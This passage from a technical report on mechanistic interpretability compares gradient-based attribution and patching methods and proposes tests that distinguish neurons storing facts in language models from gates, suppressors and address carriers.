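Suppose we randomise the weights, as in an untrained network, and each of the ten signals gets a random sign but keeps its size of 0.4. The signals now partly cancel, so their total is typically about 1.3 in size instead of 4. The gate's IG score shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.6 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it passes a test based on signed scores. But each signal still scores only 0.2 in size, so the wiring, which training did not change, usually keeps the gate at the top of a ranking by absolute score.

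For ordinary neurons, it is better to randomise only the later layers, which leaves the neuron's own activation intact.

**Unrelated facts.** Checking other facts would have exposed the eight GPT-2 neurons that Balogh found ranked near the top for almost every prompt. But the choice of facts matters. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron in layer 23 that seems to promote naming a capital. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. A control using only facts about people's jobs might miss how general this neuron is, but asking about the capitals of other states reveals it.

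We also need to test other facts about the same subject, because the Obama neuron would pass a test that used only facts about Trump. But a gate that opened only for questions about the capital of France would pass both controls.

**Other baselines.** Suppose the baseline comes from a prompt about Germany. If the gate is 1 on both prompts and each signal goes from 0 to 0.4, the gate scores 0 and the signals together score 4. If the signals are the same on both prompts and the gate goes from 0 to 1, the gate scores 4 and the signals score 0. With a baseline of zero, the gate would score 2.0 in both cases. A matched baseline therefore shows which part distinguishes France from Germany. It doesn't show whether that part stores the answer, because a component that only carries the word "France" also differs between the prompts.

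The gate's score is 2.4 with 5 evenly spaced steps, 2.1 with 20 and 2.02 with 100, approaching the exact value of 2.0. Adding steps makes the score more accurate but doesn't change what it measures.

### Estimating a patch with one gradient

Even if a score says nothing about storage, it could still be a good prediction of what happens when we intervene. Researchers use the name patching for ablation that replaces a component's activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from another prompt. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in an output $m$, such as the logit of "Paris", for all components from one gradient calculation, by assuming that the output responds linearly:

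$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who developed an improved version called AtP\*, identified two situations where this estimate can miss an important component.

The first problem is saturation in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two words, and its attention score for "France" is 8 higher than for the other word. After the softmax, "France" gets 99.97% of the weight, and the gradient of that weight with respect to the score is only 0.0003. If a patch makes the score for "France" 8 lower than the other word's, the weight on "France" drops to almost zero, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of only half a percentage point.

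The other is cancellation. Suppose a component adds $a$ to the output, and a later component responds by subtracting $a^2/2$, so that

$$y = a - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

At $a = 1$, the gradient is $1 - a = 0$, which gives an estimate of no change in the output when $a$ is set to zero. But the output actually falls from 0.5 to 0. The estimate misses this drop because the direct and indirect effects cancel in the gradient at $a = 1$, though they don't cancel when $a$ is set to zero.

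AtP\* deals with saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly. It deals with cancellation by running the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the gradient through the later component gives the earlier one an estimate of magnitude 1. This is too large, but it no longer makes the earlier component look irrelevant, and we can check that component by patching.

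### Repairs: EAP-IG and RelP

Integrated gradients handle both examples correctly because they average the gradient over the whole change. In the cancellation example, the average of $1 - a$ between 0 and 1 is 0.5, which equals the drop in the output.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections between components, called edges, instead of the components themselves. EAP-IG, by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), averages its gradients over several steps. In its usual form, the steps run between two inputs to the network. Arora and colleagues point out that this is nearly conductance but differs from it in one respect. It averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the component's total change, which is only right if the component changes at a steady rate. Suppose a component's activation is $y = \alpha^2$ at the fraction $\alpha$ of the path, and the output is $y^2$. The output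 rises by 1, and conductance gives 1. The shortcut gives

$$1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Another version moves the component's own activation in a straight line, as if it were an input.

RelP, the method based on relevance propagation, treats the attention patterns, the divisor in the normalising step and the sigmoid part of each MLP's gate as constants, fixed at their values on the prompt. Each gated MLP then becomes a product of two quantities that are linear in the input. Doubling the input quadruples this product, so gradient times input equals twice the output. RelP's half rule corrects this by halving the gradient wherever two such quantities multiply, so the scores sum to the output without integration. In the cancellation example, the rule changes the gradient from 0 to 0.5, which is correct.

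But RelP can't fix the attention example, because it holds the attention pattern constant. It should also give low scores to the entropy neurons in GPT-2, which work mainly by changing the divisor. Which control points get a high score therefore depends on the method. Ranking the neurons in GPT-2's last MLP with RelP might miss some of those that Balogh found, even on the same network and prompts.

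### Current benchmark results

To compare scores with interventions, researchers often select the highest-scoring components, called a circuit, and ablate everything else. With $m(C)$ for the output when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ for the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

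A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the whole model.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). They scored neurons on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons left little of the behaviour. IG needed larger circuits, and it took ten backward passes where RelP took one.

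The advantage is smaller on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which looks for circuits of whole heads and MLPs. The benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with values from a matched prompt and measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Lower is better. For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report these results:

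| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, one gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| IG, components instead of edges | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
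| One gradient, components instead of edges | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only ties with a single ordinary gradient on this benchmark, although it has been called the best method. Integration helps a little when the method scores components, but not when it scores edges. Scoring edges instead of components makes a much bigger difference than integration does.

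The gradient scores therefore predict the effect of this intervention fairly well, at least for edges. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a component stores information. A circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out a gate that has the same value on both matched prompts, and it may need a gate whose value differs between them even if that gate stores nothing.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) examines how attribution scores should treat control. The method starts from the output direction of the right answer and passes it backwards through the model. Wherever signals multiply, it divides the credit between a content pathway, which supplies what a head copies or a neuron lets through, and a control pathway, which determines the attention pattern or the gate. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and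 measured how well the top-ranked ones restored the right answer by themselves. A recovery score of 100 corresponds roughly to the intact model.

| Ranking by | Factual prompts | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Size of attention heads' activations | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Gradient alone | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| Random | 27.6 | 27.5 |

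A recovery score can exceed 100 because a circuit can leave out components that suppress the answer. Ranking heads by activation size (second row) does not depend on which answer we are asking about, yet it beats attribution patching on both tasks. A good recovery score is therefore weak evidence that a ranking found anything specific to a fact. The paper tested IG only on input words, not on components.

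Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much credit went to the control and content pathways. Component scores on factual prompts were best when control received about 80% of the credit, while scores for input words were best when content received 50% to 70%. If this holds more widely, a component score that predicts interventions well has to give a lot of credit to whatever operates the gates. Such a score would be good at finding control points but, for the same reason, would be a poor guide to which components store the answer.

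### What gradient scores do well

Gradient scores agree best with interventions where the effects are large. Jantsch and colleagues patched all 1,024 attention heads of the Llama model on 200 IOI prompts and compared each head's effect with its gradient score. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same on both lists. Among heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the signs always agreed. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

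Gradient scores are also much faster to compute than patching effects. On a reading-comprehension dataset with long prompts, computing the scores took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371, about 42 times as long. In a large model, it is sensible to use the scores to choose a shortlist of components and then patch only those. Patching can remove false positives from the shortlist, but it won't find components that the scores missed.

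Gradients can also be useful for ranking whole layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's loss rises when they bypass a layer and, separately, how much each layer's weights change when they fine-tune the model on a new task. In transformers, rankings by the size of the weight gradient agreed more with the effect of bypassing a layer than with how much its weights changed during fine-tuning. This result is more encouraging for gradients than Ye's results on small sorting networks, although neither study used integrated gradients.

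The paper's review of earlier work contains two errors, though neither affects the measurements. It says that Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness together, but IG satisfies all three. It also says that gradient maps stay the same when the weights are randomised, but plain gradients were among the methods that passed the randomisation test, which means their maps changed.

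Their main result matters for adapting the label-randomisation test to facts, for example by training a model on swapped capitals and looking for the weights that change. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the model tended to depend most on early layers, while fine-tuning changed the late layers most. In two larger models, how much the model depended on a layer was almost unrelated to how much fine-tuning changed it. So if training on swapped capitals mainly changes a late layer, that layer may hold the new answers without ever having stored the old ones.

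## Tests that tell storage from routing

To find out whether the information about France comes from a gate or from the signals that pass through it, we have to change the country, what we ask about it, or the weights.

### Integrated gradients from a comparison prompt

Instead of starting the IG path from zero, we can start it from the activations on a matched prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is". It also helps to score the difference between two logits, $D = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Berlin}}$, because changes to other words' logits don't affect it. The score becomes

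$$\text{IG}_i = \left(x_i^{\text{France}} - x_i^{\text{Germany}}\right) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As before, a gate that has the same value on both prompts scores zero. If we ignore the normalising step, a suppressor that only lowers the logit of "the" also scores zero, even if its activation differs between the prompts, because it doesn't change $D$.

A real gate will rarely have exactly the same value on two prompts, but if the values are close, its score will be low, though not zero. Suppose a gate is 1 on the France prompt and 0.8 on the Germany prompt, and the signals that favour "Paris" add up to 4 on the first and 0 on the second. If we score the logit of "Paris" alone, with the Germany prompt as the baseline, the gate gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the signals together get 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. From a zero baseline, the gate and the signals would each get 2.0.

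An address carrier gets a high score, because its activation depends on which country we ask about.

The method can also miss weights that store information. In the earlier example where the signals were the same on both prompts and the gate opened only for France, the gate got the whole score. But the answer could have come from the weights that supply the signals.

A single comparison can also mislead in other ways. A neuron that responds to any country where people speak a Romance language would score highly when we compare France with Germany, but close to zero when we compare France with Italy, so it is worth averaging over many countries.

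If we change only one neuron from its France value to its Germany value, its score equals the resulting change in $D$, so we again don't need to integrate.

### The interchange test

That replacement tests whether the answer "Paris" depends on the neuron's France value. An interchange test checks whether the France value is enough to move the answer to another prompt towards "Paris". We record a component's activation on the France prompt, copy it into a run on the Germany prompt, and let the later components compute from the copied value. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two countries.

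Copying a gate that is equally open on both prompts changes nothing, and copying a suppressor of "the" doesn't help "Paris" against "Berlin".

But an address carrier passes the test. In the simple memory from the background section, a matrix $W$ turns the vector for a question into the vector for its answer. If we replace the Germany question with the France question, the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", even though the question vector contains neither capital and we haven't changed $W$, which stores both.

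To separate an address from an answer, we can also change what we are asking. Suppose we copy the activation from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of Germany is". There are three likely results:

- If the answer stays "German", the component could be a gate or a suppressor.
- If the answer shifts towards "French", the component probably carries the country, and later components look up the language.
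- If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component probably carries the capital itself.

This test works only if the component carries the country separately from the rest of the question. A component that carries "capital of France" as a single combined address would also produce "Paris". And a component that carries the capital itself may have received it from elsewhere in the network, so a clear shift to "Paris" doesn't prove that the component's own weights supply the answer.

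A negative result is also easy to misread. Suppose "Berlin" leads "Paris" by 3 on the Germany prompt, and each of ten neurons would shift the difference $D$ by 0.4. Copying one neuron leaves "Berlin" in first place, while copying all ten puts "Paris" ahead. We should therefore measure the change in $D$ as well as the top answer, and copy the whole layer's activations as a control. If that doesn't put "Paris" ahead either, the failure isn't specific to the neurons we chose. Balogh's five transplants failed as we would expect if the neurons were gates, but we would expect the same result in a layer that carries little of the answer.

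Causal tracing, the method that Hase and colleagues tested, is similar to the interchange test, but its second run uses the same prompt, with random noise added to the subject's name, rather than a prompt about another subject.

In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.1% when "Space Needle" is scrambled. If restoring an MLP's activations raises that probability, the trace marks those activations as important.

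Comparing a subject with a scrambled version of its name is less informative than comparing it with another real subject. A gate that opens only for names the model recognises would be closed in the noised run. If enough of the signal survived the noise, restoring the gate alone could recover the answer "Seattle". In an interchange between the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, the gate would be open in both runs, so copying it would change nothing.

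### Value neurons and query neurons

The interchange test treats a component's output as a single unit. For an MLP neuron, we can also examine the output weights $v$. If the neuron's activation is $m$ and $u_w$ is the column of the final matrix for the word $w$, the neuron adds $m\,(v \cdot u_w)$ directly to that word's logit, apart from the normalising step. Computing $v \cdot u_w$ for every word in the vocabulary shows which words the neuron promotes.

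A neuron can also work indirectly, by changing the activations of later components. Suppose neuron $q$ raises the activation of a later neuron $r$ from 0 to 2, and each unit of $r$ adds 2 to the logit of "Paris". Zeroing either neuron lowers the logit by 4, so ablation doesn't distinguish them. But if we hold $r$ at 2 while zeroing $q$, the logit doesn't change. So $q$'s effect of 4 is entirely indirect, while $r$'s is entirely direct.

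Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call neurons like $r$ value neurons and neurons like $q$ query neurons. To find value neurons, they take the unfinished residual stream $x$ just before a neuron's contribution, apply the final matrix early, and measure how much the contribution raises the log-probability of the right answer:

$$\text{score} = \log p(w \mid x + m v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

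They include $x$ because a contribution's effect on a word's probability also depends on the logits of the other words. Suppose four words have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first a probability of 3%. Adding 3 to its logit and 1 to the others raises this to 20%. Adding 6 to its logit and 4 to the others has the same effect, so the amount added to the right answer's logit does not by itself determine how much its probability rises.

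They tested the score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. There were 1,350 prompts for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt, they zeroed the weights of the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons and measured the average probability of the right answer:

| Ten neurons chosen by | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
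| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Activation, divided by the answer's rank among the words the neuron promotes | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Size of activation alone | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Ten neurons therefore provide much of the support for an answer. The last row includes a comparison that Balogh's knockout lacked, though it was made on other models. Removing the most active neurons also made the right answer more likely.

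Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their score with integrated gradients, which they considered too computationally intensive for single neurons. Scaling a whole layer at once would have made the computation feasible.

The method finds query neurons by computing how well each neuron's output matches the input weights of the value neurons. A strong match means that the neuron helps to activate the value neurons. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Zeroing 300 value neurons, 200 in attention heads and 100 in MLPs, lowered it by more than 99%. Both groups therefore look essential under ablation, although the method selects query neurons for activating value neurons rather than for promoting the answer themselves.

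### Direct effects and fact lookup

Yu and Ananiadou's own results give reasons to doubt their description of value neurons as storing knowledge. One value neuron in layer 29 of GPT-2 large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland, Belarus, Norway and other countries. It could help the model answer with a country, but it does little to determine which one. In the same model, 71 neurons were among the top 300 value neurons for more than half of the questions about capitals, compared with 18 in Llama-7B.

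An attention head that copies "Paris" from an earlier position, after another component has looked it up, would have the same direct effect on the output as a head that stores the fact. In Llama-7B, the attention heads' direct contribution to the correct capital was slightly larger than that of the MLPs. Yu and Ananiadou take this as evidence that attention layers store knowledge too, but copying could also explain it.

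Guo and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from direct effects. On their account, components that write the answer straight to the output mostly extract it, and the lookup happens earlier. For a dataset of varied facts, they located the two stages with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone:

1. They measured the direct effect of every head and MLP on the gap between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's. They took the components with the largest effects to be the extraction mechanism.
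2. They then changed only the paths from each MLP to those components. They treated the MLPs that contributed most through these paths as the fact-lookup layers.

So a large direct effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for storage. An early layer that stores the capital might write it in a form that only later layers can decode, and its output weights would look like noise. The layer 10 MLP in GPT-2 Small may do this.

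An address carrier and a gate that acts on later components both have little or no direct effect, although the address carrier's output weights may promote the name of the country. A suppressor has a direct effect on competing words. Reading the output weights is therefore a good way to find a suppressor in a late layer, but it does not reliably rule out a content store in an early one.

### Planting information in known weights

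Tests on activations can at best narrow down where an answer comes from. To check whether a method finds the right weights, it helps to have a model where we already know which weights store the information. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made such models by planting new information in known weights.

They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on earlier text. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested how well each localisation method identified those neurons.

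IG was one of the methods, with a zero baseline and a whole layer scaled together. Two others, Slimming and Hard Concrete, came from research on shrinking networks. They learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons that each method found, when 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and the method could choose 0.1%:

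| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not tested |
| IG | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activation times size of output weights | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

IG did far better than chance, so its scores contain information about where the planted sentence is. But because it chose as many neurons as were planted, about 86% of its choices in GPT-2 XL were wrong. With 1% of neurons planted and 1% chosen, it found 20.5% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 Small and 4.3% in GPT-2 XL. In both Pythia models, a score that ignores the answer did better than IG at the 0.1% level, possibly because training enlarged the planted output weights, which that score would detect.

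Chang and colleagues suggest that the masks do better because they evaluate many neurons together, while the other methods evaluate each one individually. This would help when some neurons can compensate for the loss of others.

The test doesn't show what the neurons IG wrongly chose were doing. They could be gates, or they could have already promoted words in the sentence before the planting. Some planted neurons may also not be content stores. In an early layer, a planted neuron's new output weights might work by activating later neurons that already promote the right words, which would make it a query neuron. The planting is also artificial, since ordinary training doesn't confine a sentence to randomly chosen neurons.

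Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on text that the models had memorised during ordinary training. They removed 0.5% of the neurons in each layer except the lowest and measured how many tokens the model still reproduced correctly. In Pythia 2.8B, removing the neurons selected with IG lowered accuracy by 30.3 percentage points on the target text and 2.1 points on other memorised texts. Removing those selected with Hard Concrete lowered it by 53.2 and 10.5 points. In Pythia 6.9B, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points for IG, and 57.7 and 14.7 points for Hard Concrete.

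This is one of the better results for IG. If IG had mainly selected neurons that affect everything, accuracy on the other texts should have fallen much more. Many of the neurons may still be address carriers for the target text, which would be specific to that text without storing its words.

### Planting at the level of single weights

A more recent experiment comes closer to ordinary training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. During training, text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights.

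They did this because there was no independent record of where a normal model stores a fact. If we check one attribution method against the neurons that another selects, we learn only whether the two methods agree.

Boglioni and colleagues used the models to evaluate unlearning, the removal of specific information from a trained model. They tested whether each method changed the planted weights more than the other weights. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random planted weight gets a higher score for change than a random other weight. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

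For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, had an AUC of only 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that could change only the planted weights. The oracle's AUC was 0.915, mostly because of that restriction. So a method can stop a model from giving an answer even when its changes are hardly concentrated in the weights where training stored that answer.

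They then tried to recover the addresses by training the unlearned models to answer questions about other people. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driving licence numbers. Changing the right weights therefore seems to help, but not for every kind of information.

This test would be unfair to knowledge neurons. The planted weights are scattered at random, so each neuron contains roughly the same proportion of them. A method that gives all of a neuron's weights the same score could not do much better than 0.5, however accurate its neuron scores were. To test IG on neurons, we would need models like those of Chang and colleagues, where whole neurons hold the planted data.

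### Editing and unlearning facts

Without planted data, researchers often check a localisation by editing the model at that location. But Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed almost anywhere. They mostly used ROME, which makes a small, structured change to an MLP's output matrix. At every layer they tried except the last, ROME achieved on average at least 96% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, tracing results alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success.

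When nearly every edit works, tracing has little variation left to predict. Most of the variation that the choice of layer explained probably came from failures at the last layer. The weak correlation is therefore not strong evidence that tracing locates facts badly, but it does confirm that editing is too easy a test.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures. In one, they scrambled the subject's name and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing predicted success better on this task, but choosing the layer without the trace still gave better results. According to Boglioni and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that the success of unlearning doesn't depend on targeting the parameters that localisation selects.

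Guo and colleagues used a harder test, which checks whether the old answer survives an edit. They compared edits guided by fact-lookup localisation with edits guided by output-based localisation, allowing the same number of parameters to change in each. The output-based edits changed the extraction components more, and classifiers trained on the internal activations suggested that more of the original answer remained after these edits. This would explain why edits to the lookup layers held up better under multiple-choice questions and retraining. The model uses extraction components for many facts, so changing them can block the usual route to an answer without removing the answer itself.

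Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), however, had good results with plain gradients in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that had memorised 442 paragraphs from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of one, it reproduced the next 50 exactly. To make it forget a paragraph, they trained it to lower the probability of the continuation while penalising changes to its predictions on paragraphs it hadn't memorised.

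They updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients and took ten training steps. The model forgot more of the memorised text, and changed less on other text, than when they updated every weight. Updating a random 0.1% had little effect. When they tried to replace the continuation with a different one, updating the high-gradient weights worked about as well as updating all of them.

This is evidence that gradients help to choose where to unlearn, but it doesn't show that the chosen weights store the paragraph. Ten small steps on the weights with the largest gradients will have more effect than ten on random ones. The penalty couldn't have made the selection more specific either, because its gradient is zero before the first update, when the model's predictions still match the original ones exactly.

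An attention head in layer 1 stood out most in their gradients. It attends mainly to rare words, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe", and changing one such word early in a prompt could disrupt the whole recitation. In this report's terms, the head looks more like an address carrier, because it picks out the words that identify a paragraph.

The two unlearning studies don't necessarily conflict. Stoehr and colleagues measured whether the model still recited a paragraph after its original opening. Closing a gate or breaking an address would be enough to stop the recitation. Guo and colleagues also tested whether facts came back after retraining. Unlearning the paragraphs through the high-gradient weights and then retraining the model on half of those paragraphs would show whether the other half returns.

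### What each role predicts

In the table, we assume a gate that is equally open for France and Germany, a suppressor that makes the output "the" less likely, and a content store that is active only when we ask for the capital of France.

| Test | Gate | Suppressor | Address carrier | Content store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from the Germany prompt, scoring "Paris" minus "Berlin" | 0 | 0 | High | High |
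| Copy its France value into the Germany prompt | Still "Berlin" | Still "Berlin" | Shifts towards "Paris" | Shifts towards "Paris" |
| Copy that value into a question about Germany's language | Still "German" | Still "German" | Shifts towards "French" | Shifts towards "Paris" |
| Read its output weights | No clear pattern | They lower "the" | They may promote "France" | They promote "Paris", at least in late layers |
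| Direct effect on "Paris" minus "Berlin" | Little or none | None | Little or none | Large in late layers, perhaps small in early ones |
| Overwrite the answer with a strong edit | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Disable it, then retrain on other facts | "Paris" is likely to return | "Paris" is likely to return | "Paris" may return | "Paris" stays lost, unless there is another copy |

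A gate that opens only for France is harder to recognise. If it lets through a component that always supplies "Paris", it behaves like the content store in the first three rows. But its output weights don't contain "Paris", and disabling the gate would leave the answer stored in the component behind it.

### An order for testing one neuron

If IG with a zero baseline ranks a neuron near the top for "Paris", it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute and continue only while the neuron could still plausibly store content.

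1. **Ablate it.** Set the neuron to zero, and then to its average over questions about many capitals. If only zeroing lowers the probability of "Paris", the neuron probably does much the same thing for every capital.
2. **Use its value from other countries.** Replace its activation with its value on questions about Germany, Italy and others, and measure the change in "Paris" minus the other capital. For one neuron, this gives the IG score from a comparison prompt.
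3. **Run the interchange tests.** Copy its France value into those questions, and then into questions about languages or currencies. A shift towards "French" points to an address carrier.
4. **Separate direct from indirect effects.** Hold the later components fixed and measure what remains of the neuron's effect. Read its output weights to see whether they promote "Paris" in particular or capitals in general.
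5. **Remove only the answer.** Let $d$ be the direction of "Paris" minus the average direction of other capitals, and change the output weights to

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

This edit removes whatever in the neuron's output directly favours "Paris" over other capitals and leaves the rest intact. It barely changes a gate or an address carrier, since their output weights contain little of $d$. If the neuron is a content store in a late layer, the edit should make "Paris" less likely in every wording of the question, without changing the network's answers about the capital of Germany or other facts about France. In an early layer, we would first have to find out how the network represents "Paris" there.

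6. **Try to bring the answer back.** Retrain the edited model on other facts and ask about France again, including in multiple-choice form. If "Paris" returns, another component can still supply it.

Most neurons will probably fail one of the first two steps. Some will fail wrongly, because those steps cannot distinguish a content store that is equally active for every country from a constant gate. If ablating a neuron has a large effect but its value hardly varies between countries, its output weights are still worth reading. If no single neuron passes, the same steps can be run on groups of neurons or on a whole MLP, where a fact spread over many neurons would have a larger effect.
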